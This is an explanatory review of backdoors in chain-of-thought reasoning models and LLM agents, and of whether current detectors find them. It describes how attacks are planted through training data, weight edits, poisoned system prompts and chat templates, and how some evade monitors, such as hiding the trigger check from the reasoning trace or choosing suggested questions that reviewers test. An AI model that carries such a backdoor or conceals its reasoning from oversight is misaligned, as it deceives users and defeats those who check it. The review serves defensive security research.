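# Backdoors in chain-of-thought reasoning models and language model agents, and whether existing detectors find them

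## Backdoors, reasoning models and agents

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has built into a machine-learning model to appear only under a chosen condition. At all other times the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of the field by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to work on image classifiers from 2017. Language models have the same problem, and it has grown because many of them now write out their reasoning before they answer, and many run as agents that use tools over many steps.

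### A toy backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative by adding reviews to its training set. Each added review contains the same rare word and is labelled "positive", whatever opinion it expresses. The trained classifier handles ordinary reviews about as well as it would have without the added ones, but it labels a harshly negative review positive if the review contains the rare word. The word is the *trigger*, the condition that activates the backdoor, and the flipped label is the *payload*, what the model does once triggered.

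Two rates describe how well such a backdoor works. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered cases in which the payload appears. If a tester inserts the word into 500 negative reviews and the classifier calls 480 of them positive, the rate is 96%. The *false trigger rate* is the share of untriggered cases in which the payload appears. If the classifier calls 15 of the same 500 reviews positive without the word, the rate is 3%. Clean classifiers also make mistakes, so a false trigger rate means little without the same count for a clean model. If a clean classifier also gets 15 of the 500 wrong, the 3% is ordinary error, not an effect of the backdoor.

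A trigger can be a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a word, as in some attacks that Hu and colleagues list. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a backdoor, built by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, that is triggered by the length of the input. The model switches behaviour once the input passes a certain number of tokens (the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes), so a filter that looks for suspicious wording can't detect the trigger. In separate work on scanning models for backdoors, Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often set off the payload too.

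### What a reasoning model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, writes a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before its answer. In the trace, it breaks up the problem, tries things and corrects itself. Hu and colleagues call this explicit reasoning, in contrast to implicit reasoning, where a model infers a rule from a few examples in its prompt and gives only the answer.

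Because the answer depends on the trace, an attacker who can alter the trace can often alter the answer. But the answer doesn't always follow from the trace. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, run from its published weights with no outside filter. When the security firm's researchers asked for code on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, the model refused 45% of the time. Before those refusals, it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its trace, frequently with code snippets. Someone reading only the trace would have expected the model to comply, but its answer was a one-line apology.

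### How an agent works

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. It writes a thought, chooses an action such as a terminal command or a web search, and receives an *observation*, which is whatever the tool or environment returns. Then it goes round again. Write *h*ₜ for everything in the record before step *t* (the system prompt, the user's task, and all earlier thoughts, actions and observations) and θ for the model's parameters, also called its weights. One step is then:

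- thought: *z*ₜ ~ P(*z* | *h*ₜ ; θ)
- action: *a*ₜ ~ P(*a* | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ ; θ)
- observation: *o*ₜ ~ E(*o* | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The model generates the thought *z*ₜ and the action *a*ₜ, and the environment, E, generates the observation *o*ₜ. In practice, the observation depends on the actions taken so far and on outside conditions, such as the date or whether a server is down. Appending *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ to the record *h*ₜ gives *h*ₜ₊₁. The full record of a run is its *trajectory*.

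In November 2026, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos demonstrated a backdoor inside this loop by altering ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model made for terminal work, and setting it to repair a web server. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the agent did its job properly for three turns. Then the server returned an ordinary connection error, and the model's next action was a command to download and run an outside script. Because the trigger was in an observation, a filter on the user's request would have missed it.

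### Weights or context

In the notation above, an attacker can influence the model's next thought by tampering with the parameters θ or the record *h*ₜ. A *weight backdoor* is put into θ by training the model or by editing it directly, as Papailiopoulos did. A *context attack* leaves θ alone and works through text that the model reads, such as a prompt, a set of examples, a stored memory or a web page. The trigger of a weight backdoor also arrives as text in *h*ₜ, so finding a trigger there doesn't show which kind of attack it belongs to. The two kinds differ in whether the rule that links trigger to payload is in the weights or in the text. In principle, one can test this by feeding the same record to a clean copy of the model. If the payload disappears, the rule was in the weights; otherwise, it was in the text.

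The literature calls both of these "backdoors", and some cases look alike from outside. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes model files in which an attacker had rewritten the *chat template*, a small program shipped with a model that assembles the exact text the model reads before each reply. In some of these files, a particular phrase in the user's message makes the template insert a forged system instruction that the user never sees. The attack has a trigger and a payload, and the model behaves normally the rest of the time. But it is a context attack, because the weights are untouched and the same model is harmless with a clean template.

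Hu and colleagues sort attacks on reasoning differently, by what happens to the reasoning itself. In an *associative* attack the trigger leads straight to a behaviour and the model bypasses its reasoning; one example makes DeepSeek-R1 skip its trace and answer at once. In a *passive* attack the model follows a rule or instruction that the attacker has planted, for instance to pad its reasoning to great length. In an *active* attack the model sees doctored examples or worked reasoning and generalises the flaw to new problems by itself. The survey's main table lists 26 attacks with their points of entry, and a count shows how the two ways of sorting overlap:

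| Class | Enters through training data | Enters through text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4 | 2 |
| Passive | 7 | 3 |
| Active | 0 | 10 |

More than half of these "reasoning-based backdoors", including every active one, are therefore context attacks. A few are backdoors only in a loose sense. For example, an attack that inserts an early error into the model's reasoning and lets it spread has no real dormant phase. The boundary between passive and active is also unclear, since some attacks that the survey classifies as passive work through examples in the prompt.

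The success rates in the same table run from above 60% to above 95%, on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. These are the best figures from each original paper on its own benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The survey also gives the drop in accuracy on clean inputs, but this doesn't measure the false trigger rate. A payload that appeared in one of every two hundred untriggered cases would barely change the accuracy.

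### Who could plant one

A model's supplier can put a backdoor in its weights. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a freely downloadable model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system would give an outsider the same access as the supplier, so models that a company builds for itself are also exposed.

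A supplier of training data can backdoor a model without access to its weights. The length-triggered backdoor took as few as 90 poisoned examples, few enough to hide in a crowdsourced dataset or a corpus bought from a contractor. The developer then unknowingly installs the backdoor by training on the data.

The other suppliers can directly mount only context attacks. One is whoever writes the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Businesses build customised assistants this way. Hu and colleagues cite an attack on such assistants, built on GPT and Llama 2 models, that hides a conditional instruction among the legitimate ones and succeeds more than 90% of the time. Anyone who repackages a model file and rewrites its chat template is in much the same position.

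The last is anyone who can write to a memory store or document collection that the model consults. In the survey's example, the attacker seeds a knowledge base with documents that imitate the model's style of reasoning, and the attack succeeds in more than 60% of cases with Qwen2.5. An agent's memory is vulnerable in the same way, because notes saved in one run become context in the next. Strangers can also plant text on any web page an agent might visit, although this is usually called prompt injection.

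### Detectors, and how to score them

Defences fall into five broad families. Trigger search, or trigger inversion, looks for an input that makes a suspect model produce its payload. Weight inspection compares a model's parameters with a trusted original or looks for unusual values. Activation probes are simple classifiers, usually linear, that detect a property, such as the presence of a trigger, from the model's internal activations. Text and probability checks examine the model's output and the probability of each token. Removal by training tries to overwrite any backdoor without first searching for it.

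Some of these defences work only against backdoors in the weights, or only against attacks in the context. Inspecting the weights cannot reveal a context attack, and replacing a bad chat template does not remove a backdoor in the weights. Probes and text checks run while the model is working, so they could in principle catch either.

Most studies evaluate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three triggered runs suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean runs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The triggered run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one triggered and one clean run (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has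 an AUROC of 1.0.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. In the example, catching all three triggered runs requires a threshold of 0.4 or below, which also flags one clean run in three. The problem is much worse when triggered runs are rare. If one run in 10,000 is triggered, a detector that catches 90% of triggered runs and flags only 1% of clean ones will raise about a hundred false alarms for each triggered run it catches.

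### Has anyone found one in the wild?

No public report up to the end of November 2026 appears to confirm that an attacker has planted a weight backdoor of this kind in a deployed model. Researchers created all the weight backdoors described above. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique, but that statement does not cover backdoors introduced through training data.

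Context attacks, by contrast, have been found in public models. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. He found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two hid a Windows trojan in the model file, and the other three used poisoned templates to make agents fetch and run a script. Three days later, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that all five repositories had been disabled, but a file with the same fingerprint as one of the originals was still available from Ollama, another distributor of models. Düzgün's tool detects poisoned templates and stray bytes but does not check the weights, so his results are not evidence for or against the presence of weight backdoors.

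The nearest thing to a weight backdoor in a released model is CrowdStrike's other finding about DeepSeek-R1. With a neutral prompt, 19% of the code it wrote was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the programming task. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses to each of 121 prompt wordings and had another language model grade them. That model had reached 91% accuracy against a human on a sample of 85, so the exact size of any one increase is uncertain.

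This would be a very poor backdoor, with an attack success rate of 27.2% and a false trigger rate of 19%. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line gave certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. If that is right, the weights contain trigger-like behaviour that no attacker put there, and a detector that looks for conditional behaviour might well flag it.

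The lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. Papailiopoulos concedes that no scan can prove a model safe, and that reliably detecting weight edits requires the original weights, which a downloader may not have. The evidence for detectors is also limited because they have been tested on backdoors that researchers planted in order to study them. Microsoft tested its trigger-search scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with backdoors its own team had inserted. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objects that catching experimental edits does not show that a detector would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

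## Triggers that appear in the model's own reasoning

Every trigger described so far comes from outside the model, such as a rare word in a review, the length of a prompt, or a server's error message. But a model's next token also depends on what it has just written, and an attacker can make that text the trigger. The user then sends an ordinary question, and whether the backdoor fires depends on what the model writes while solving it.

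### Definition

Write *x* for everything the model receives before it starts to reason, including the user's question, and *z* for the reasoning trace it then writes. A backdoor has a *query trigger* if its condition is a property of the question. Anyone who knows the trigger can check for it before the model has produced a single token. A backdoor has a *mid-reasoning trigger* if its condition is a property of *z*. The model samples its trace, so the same question can meet the condition on one run and not on the next. The chance that the backdoor fires on a given question is

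*p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) × *s*

where *q*(*x*) is the chance that the trace meets the condition and *s* is the attack success rate once it has. With a query trigger, *q* is always 0 or 1. With a mid-reasoning trigger, it can be anything in between.

This definition doesn't depend on where the payload appears. Many attacks that corrupt the reasoning have their trigger in the question, so they count as query-trigger attacks. The survey by Hu and colleagues instead sorts attacks by what happens to the reasoning, so it lists *ShadowCoT* (2025), whose trigger is a phrase in the prompt, alongside *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), whose trigger appears in the reasoning itself.

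An experimenter can test whether the trigger is in the trace by stopping the model before the payload begins, replacing the suspected trigger with something equivalent, and letting the model continue. If the payload no longer appears, the trigger was in the trace. Some cases are borderline. For example, a question that asks for a total nearly always leads to addition, so *q* is close to 1, and a filter that reads only questions could learn to predict the trigger.

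### BadChain: the trigger is in the question

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks models through the worked examples that people put in a prompt to show a model how to reason. The attacker rewrites some of the examples so that the question contains the trigger, the solution ends with an extra false step, and the answer matches that step. When the attacker adds the trigger to a user's question, the model tends to copy the false step into its own solution. The attacker needs access to the user's prompt, which a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who had compromised a chat interface would have.

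The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on six sets of arithmetic, common-sense and letter-manipulation questions. The average attack success rate, meaning the share of replies that contained the false step, ranged from 76.6% for Llama 2 to 97.0% for GPT-4. The models gave the attacker's intended answer less often, because that also required them to get the rest of the problem right. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4 wrote the false step in 82% to 95% of cases but reached the attacker's answer in just under half. An older attack that changed the examples' answers without adding a false step never had a success rate above 18.3%, so the newer attack's success seems to depend mostly on the written step, which is visible to anyone who reads the trace.

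The trigger's position also mattered on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, GPT-4 produced the payload 97% of the time in the main experiment, where the trigger came at the end of the question, but only 6% of the time when the trigger was in the middle. A tester who guessed the right trigger but put it in the middle would probably have missed the backdoor.

Xiang and colleagues point out that defences which clean the training data or inspect the model cannot find this attack, because it changes neither. They tried two defences that scramble the worked examples before they reach the model. Shuffling the steps cut the attack's success on GSM8K from 97.0% to 37.7%, and lowered GPT-4's accuracy on clean prompts from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words cut the attack's success to 0.4%, but accuracy fell to 53.5%. The team judges both defences ineffective, which is fair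 for arithmetic but rather harsh for common-sense questions. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, shuffling the words cut the attack's success from 99.1% to 0.7% and lowered accuracy by less than four points.

### DarkMind: the trigger is in the trace

Guo and colleagues put their instruction in the system-prompt template of a customised assistant, without changing the model's weights or the user's question. Under this instruction, the model changes a calculation or an answer if a certain arithmetic operation, letter or common word appears in its own solution, rather than in the question. With an *instant* trigger, the model alters the step where the condition holds, and the error carries forward. With a *retrospective* trigger, it finishes a correct solution, checks it for the condition, and then changes the answer.

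The team tested five models on eight datasets. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in triggered cases on three of those datasets, with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

| Model | Arithmetic operation (GSM8K) | Common word (CSQA) | Letter (last-letter task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.5% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 | 72.0% | 13.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 66.5% | 94.4% |
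| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 67.2% | 95.1% |
| o1 | 100% | 68.5% | 99.3% |

The arithmetic column makes the attack look more effective than it is, because any wrong answer counts as a success. On MATH, this makes the measure nearly meaningless for a weak model. Llama 3 without a backdoor got only 21.8% of those problems right, and its reported attack success rate with the same trigger was 50.4%, below its ordinary error rate of 78.2%. The word and letter triggers are better evidence because success requires one particular wrong answer. With those triggers, only the three stronger models followed the rule at all reliably.

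All of these figures are values of *s*. They exclude runs in which the trigger never appeared, so they don't measure how likely a user's question is to activate the backdoor.

The models also applied the rule unreliably. In one test of the common-word trigger, GPT-4o activated the backdoor 13 times when the word was absent and missed the trigger twice when it was present. The reported combined score implies about 46 correct activations, so more than one activation in five was false. Without the instruction to check the finished solution, false activations rose to 44. Another test used addition as the trigger on 125 GSM8K questions. GPT-4o used addition at 102 steps and altered the sum at 75 of them, and the rate rose from 47% at the first step to 94% at the third. On a weaker model, the damage would show up in ordinary testing, because Llama 3's accuracy on clean last-letter questions fell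 from 69.0% to 31.9%.

*DarkMind* also compares its attack directly with BadChain on StrategyQA, reporting 93% against BadChain's 52%. Both attacks put the trigger in the user's question for that test, so the result isn't evidence about triggers that appear mid-reasoning.

Guo and colleagues know of no effective defence. Scrambling worked examples doesn't help, because the attack doesn't use any. They had some hope that statistics on the replies could reveal the attack. Across 100 GPT-4o replies, the backdoored assistant used a noticeably different mix of tokens, because it wrote out its check for the trigger. But adding a line to the template that told the model not to write out the check removed most of the difference, and the attack success rate fell only from 67.2% to 64.5%. The rule is still written in plain language in the template, which users can't normally read but the platform hosting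 the assistant can. The team reports that the attack got past the platform's safeguards, which is better evidence that the safeguards were weak than that the rule was well hidden.

### Could such a trigger live in the weights?

BadChain and DarkMind both put the backdoor in the model's context, so *Thought-Transfer* (2026) classes them as test-time attacks. They show that a capable model can apply a conditional rule to its own reasoning while the rule is in its context, but not whether training could store such a rule in the weights or how often the model would then apply it. Both teams found stronger models more vulnerable, but this may only reflect better instruction-following, in which case it might not hold for backdoors in the weights.

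Most published weight backdoors in reasoning models have triggers in the query. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), a trigger at the end of the user's input makes a fine-tuned model skip its reasoning. In *Unreal Thinking* (2026), a trigger appended to the prompt changes both the trace and the answer. Weight backdoors with triggers in the reasoning trace do not seem to be well documented in work from 2025 and 2026, though two studies come close.

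Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and DeepSeek-R1 to comply with harmful requests if a particular ordinary word had occurred in the model's own previous answer. The user's first question leads the model towards the word without containing it. The word appeared in 22% to 65% of runs, and once it had appeared, the models complied 84% to 100% of the time. When it failed to appear, they still refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests. For DeepSeek-R1 at the lowest dose of poisoned data, *q* was 36.5% and *s* was 83.8%, so the backdoor fired in about 31% of runs. (The team chose moderately effective questions on purpose, in order to have enough untriggered runs to study. With better ones, *q* approaches 100%.)

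They also ran a version of the editing test on Llama 2. They kept the harmful request identical and swapped one word in the previous answer. In 95 of 100 pairs, the trigger word weakened an internal signal associated with refusal. So a model's weights can encode a rule about text the model itself generated. But the trigger word was in a finished answer from an earlier turn, not a reasoning trace, and the experiments covered only two-turn conversations.

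Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tested triggers inside the reasoning trace, with weaker results. They fine-tuned Qwen-32B on false links between four mathematical problems, so that a model asked to solve one would switch to solving another. At the highest poisoning dose, when a user posed problem two, the trace ended on problem three 79% of the time. When the model started from problem one and reached problem two by itself, it went on to problem three in only 3 of 83 cases. The gap could be an artefact of the training data, since every poisoned example stopped after one jump and may have taught the model to jump only once. An attacker who trained for longer chains might do better.

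### One question, ten samples

Suppose a backdoor has addition as its trigger and a wrong final answer as its payload, and a tester asks the model for 15 × 12. The model can multiply directly or split the problem into 150 + 30, which uses addition. If it splits the problem in 40% of samples and the payload follows in 75% of those, the backdoor fires on this question with probability *p* = 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

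A test that samples the question once will miss the backdoor 70% of the time. With *n* independent samples, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for ten samples is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The cost rises quickly as the trigger gets rarer:

| Share of samples in which it fires | Missed by 1 sample | Missed by 10 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
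| 30% | 70% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |

Repeating a question helps only if the reasoning traces differ. At temperature 0, the model always picks its most probable next token, so ten runs will give more or less the same trace. If the model multiplies directly in that trace, repeating the question will never reveal the backdoor. Foerster and colleagues ran their backdoor tests at temperature 1 to give the trigger more chances to appear, but measured benchmark accuracy at temperature 0, as many evaluations do.

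A test that asks many questions once each isn't blind. A hundred questions like this one would produce about thirty failures. The trouble starts when the tester follows one up, because a rerun of the failed question comes back correct 70% of the time and the failure looks like a random slip. Majority voting can hide the pattern as well. If a system takes five samples and returns the most common answer, and the payload always gives the same wrong number, then a backdoor that fires in 30% of samples changes the final answer only 16% of the time. (Voting gave no protection in Guo and colleagues' arithmetic tests, presumably because most solutions to those problems needed the trigger operation anyway.)

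The variation between samples is also useful, because the tester can compare different reasoning on the same question. In ten samples of 15 × 12, the tester might find four that used addition, three of them wrong, and six that didn't, all of them right. If the errors were unrelated to addition, all three would fall among those four samples about one time in thirty. That is suggestive, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to check hundreds of features of the trace, and would find many equally unlikely coincidences. The evidence becomes convincing only when the same feature accompanies errors across many questions.

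Randomness in the model's reasoning also makes it harder for the attacker to control when the trigger appears. Customised assistants usually display a few suggested opening questions, and Guo and colleagues wanted ones that wouldn't expose the backdoor. They sampled several solutions to each candidate question and preferred questions whose solutions avoided the trigger. The trigger still appeared in 4% of the chosen openers, compared with 23% of openers picked at random. A reviewer who tries only the suggested questions is therefore less likely to find the backdoor, because the attacker selected those questions to avoid the trigger.

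### Which checks lose sight of the trigger

A filter on the user's input cannot detect this kind of trigger, because the trigger isn't in the question. Zhang and colleagues tested three defences: one looks for odd words in the input, one paraphrases it, and one checks how the model reacts to small changes in it. Across four models and three levels of poisoning, the attack success rate stayed above 80% in 33 of 36 tests and never fell below 71%. A filter that also reads the system prompt could catch DarkMind's instruction, but not a backdoor in the model's weights.

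When the trigger appears in the model's own reasoning, searching over user inputs is harder but can still work. No input contains the trigger, but some make the model more likely to generate it, so the search has to sample the model's output several times for each candidate input before discarding that input.

The trace contains the trigger, but a plus sign or a common word isn't suspicious by itself. Consistency checks look for steps that don't follow from one another, so they could catch a sum that is off by one. They need a trace that records what the model did, and the DarkMind variant that leaves its check for the trigger out of the trace shows that this record can easily be incomplete. Checks on wording can't be applied to the reasoning of some newer models, which reason in strings of numbers instead of words. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) examines backdoors in these models.

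Activation probes can still work if they keep running while the model writes, because the trigger doesn't exist yet at the end of the user's question. Monitors that check only the final answer or action have no access to the trigger, but they don't need it because they check for the payload. They catch the payload only on runs where it appears.

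## Backdoors that change the reasoning trace

Researchers have built backdoors whose payload is a change in the reasoning trace. Depending on the backdoor, a triggered model reasons wrongly, skips its reasoning, or writes far more of it than the question needs. Some of these backdoors change the trace without changing the answer, which complicates finding backdoors by reading traces.

### Wrong steps

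An attacker can make a reasoning model give a wrong answer by making it reason wrongly. Xiang et al. and Guo et al. did this through text in the model's context. *DecepChain*, an attack published by Shen et al. in 2025, puts the behaviour in the model's weights. When the trigger is present, the model writes plausible but flawed reasoning and reaches a wrong answer.

In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran DecepChain on five open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, poisoning 5% of the training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the triggered model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 77.3% of GSM8K's school math problems and 99.6% of a set of common-sense questions. Without the trigger, it got 71.8% of the GSM8K problems right, compared with 73.2% for a clean model. But the attack was erratic, and never produced the chosen answer on a set of multiple-choice math problems. On the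 common-sense questions, it succeeded 99.9% of the time with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but failed completely with the 3-billion-parameter one. Zeng and colleagues were comparing DecepChain with their own attack, at a poisoning rate where theirs works well, so these results may understate what DecepChain can do.

They also had a stronger language model judge whether the triggered traces were sound. It accepted 67% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces for the common-sense questions, where nearly every answer was the attacker's, and 64% for the multiple-choice math problems, where none was. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a general verdict on soundness is weak evidence of whether a backdoor has fired.

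### No reasoning

In *BoT*, the early version of *To Think or Not to Think*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to answer immediately when the question contained a trigger. They poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples. With the trigger, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote no reasoning on 97.7% of inputs, and its average output shrank from 1,487 tokens to 18. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, fell from 93.0% to 25.0%.

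Without the trigger, 97.4% of replies still contained detailed reasoning, a false trigger rate of 2.6%. The unmodified model always reasoned, even when prompted to answer without thinking, so the fine-tuning probably caused the false triggers.

When Zhu and colleagues sorted math problems by difficulty, accuracy fell by only 3.2% on the easiest group, compared with 82.7% on the hardest, perhaps because a model can often answer easy questions without working anything out. But on MGSM, a set of grade-school problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 15.2%, a larger drop than on MATH-500. These results are hard to reconcile, so a tester shouldn't rely on the damage being smaller on easy questions.

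The team counted an attack as successful if the model wrote nothing between the tags that enclose its reasoning. This measure misses any reasoning in the answer itself. In one variant, the 14-billion-parameter model left the reasoning section empty 99.8% of the time, but its replies averaged 641 tokens, so it may have moved some of its reasoning into the answer.

Hu and colleagues point out that a defence looking for inconsistent or harmful reasoning has nothing to inspect when the trace is empty. An empty trace is easy to notice if the operator logs trace length, but skipping the reasoning can be legitimate. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the same technique openly to save time on simple questions, and an empty trace would look normal on a system with that feature.

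### Needlessly long reasoning

The backdoor in *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues) has the opposite effect. The triggered model begins its trace with a long, fluent passage that adds nothing to the solution, and then reasons as usual. The extra tokens make each answer more expensive. On a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the backdoor made traces 17.12 times as long on MATH-500 and about 55 times as long on GSM8K, with no change in accuracy on either.

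The attack preserved the final answer in only some of the six models tested, although the paper's abstract claims that it does so without this qualification. At the same setting, the trigger cut the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 37% on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K, and that of one 7-billion model by 86% on GSM8K. Even the 32-billion model lost 7.7% on MATH-500. Several of the reported changes on GSM8K are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests small test sets, so the "no change" result for the 14-billion model may not be very precise.

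Liu and colleagues compared their backdoor with OverThink, an earlier context attack that adds a decoy problem to the text the model reads. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the backdoor more than doubled the trace's usual length in 94% of runs, compared with 20% for OverThink. An operator who knew how much reasoning a question normally takes could detect an increase this large by counting tokens. Without that baseline, a long trace could also be the result of a hard question.

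### Poisoned traces with clean answers

Whereas Liu and colleagues wanted the answer to stay the same, Foerster and colleagues wanted to change it by poisoning only the reasoning trace. They left the question and answer in each training example untouched. They expected this to be harder to spot, because reviewers can check a short question and answer fairly easily, while a trace can run to 20,000 tokens and often contains false starts.

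Each poisoned trace contains one of the false links described in the previous section, which treats the problem posed as equivalent to another, and then solves that other problem. The team fine-tuned Qwen-32B on a mix of these examples and s1, a public set of 1,000 reasoning examples. They then tested the model on 100 new versions of each of four linked math problems, 400 questions in all.

A trace counted as diverted only if it *ended* on a different problem. An answer counted as diverted if it was recognisably about a different problem. The team varied the number of poisoned examples for each link:

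| Poisoned examples per link | Traces diverted | Answers diverted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 73.0% |
| 20 | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67.0% |
| 30 | 23.75% | 5.5% | 67.25% |
| 40 | 30.75% | 4.5% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 58.0% | 11.75% | 67.5% |
| 60 | 57.5% | 13.0% | 66.75% |
| 70 | 63.75% | 14.0% | 68.0% |

At the highest dose, 255 of the 400 traces were diverted but only 56 of the answers were. So in at least 199 runs, the trace ended on the wrong problem but the answer didn't. Excluding the fourth problem, which had no onward link, 85% of traces were diverted. On two sets of coding problems, the rates were lower but the gap was similar, with 41.25% of traces and 9.25% of answers diverted in one set, and 35.75% and 8.25% in the other.

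The paper labels its largest amount of poisoned data 70×4 in the tables of backdoor results but 70×3 in the benchmark results. For the training data, 70×3 is probably right, because a chain of four problems has three links and the appendix gives a total of 210 poisoned examples. The 4 may refer to the number of problems tested. The 210 examples made up 17.4% of the training set, a large share for an attack that is supposed to go unnoticed.

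The headline figures also depend on a marker. In the main experiment, the poisoned traces contained a short string of random characters at the point where they switched problems, and the model learned to reproduce it. Without this marker, the highest dose diverted 50% of traces and 12.25% of answers. Someone reviewing the data might well notice a recurring nonsense string, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to what a careful attacker could achieve.

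Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned model scored 89.8% on a math benchmark, compared with 89.0% for a model fine-tuned without poison, and 57.6% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 54.0%. It scored lower on AIME, a high-school math competition, with 33.3% against 43.3%, but that is a difference of three problems out of 30.

For some of the questions, accuracy is poor evidence of whether the answers depended on the traces. The first problem asks for the remainder when *x*! is divided by 1,000, and the second asks the same about the product of the first *x* Fibonacci numbers. Both remainders are 0 for every *x* from 15 upwards, so a model that solved the second problem instead of the first would usually give the correct number, and 80 of the 100 traces for the first problem ended on the second. Although accuracy stayed at about two-thirds while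 diverted traces went from 10% to 64%, the answers may therefore have depended on the traces more than the last column of the table suggests. The count of diverted answers is more informative, because it depends on which problem the answer discusses.

### Does the model correct itself?

Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that a reasoning model can identify a false link partway through its trace and go back to the original problem.

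The evidence for this is limited. The model openly questioned the link in only 17 of 680 runs (2.5%). In the paper's example, it alternated between interpretations of which problem the user meant, suggested a possible mistranslation from Chinese, and then solved the wrong problem. The paper also gives examples, but no count, of less explicit cases, in which the model mentioned a link without following it or returned to the original problem without comment.

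Even a higher count wouldn't explain the gap. A trace that returns to the original problem doesn't count as diverted, so self-correction within the trace lowers the 63.75% figure. It doesn't explain why so few answers followed the traces that ended on the wrong problem. If the model corrected itself in those runs, it did so after finishing the trace.

### Does the answer ignore the trace?

The other explanation is that the model treats the trace and the answer as separate pieces of writing. Special tokens mark where each begins. In the poisoned examples, the false link always came after the token that opens the trace, and clean work always came after the token that opens the answer. The model could have learned to associate each token with the kind of text that followed it. It could also solve the problem again in the answer section, which often contained a worked solution rather than just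 a number.

Foerster and colleagues first suspected this from a few odd runs in which the model had mistakenly written extra opening tokens. At each one, the reasoning could switch to a different problem. To test whether the answer could be diverted too, the team added their random-character marker to the start of the answer section in the poisoned examples. Diverted answers rose from 14% to 19.25% at the highest dose, and from 4.5% to 8.25% at 40 examples per link. The paper mistakenly reports an increase of up to 165%. The 8.25% is 165% *of* the 5.0% found with no marker at all, so the increase is 65%. The marker had some effect, but more than four in five answers still stayed on the original problem.

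In another experiment, the team poisoned the answers as well as the traces, but only for the last problem in the chain. The model then gave diverted answers to that problem 84% of the time, while the rate for the first two problems stayed at about 14%. So the model could carry the diversion into its answer when the training data showed it doing so. Most of the other answers probably stayed clean because the training answers were clean.

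This weakens the paper's broader suggestion that reasoning models have an "emergent" robustness to backdoors. Foerster and colleagues partly concede the point, saying the result is perhaps to be expected because they poisoned only the thoughts. An attacker who can edit the traces can usually edit the answers too, though this makes the attack somewhat easier to detect. The experiments show that poisoning traces alone is a weak way to control answers, at least for one model on a few families of problems, but not that reasoning protects a model against backdoors in general.

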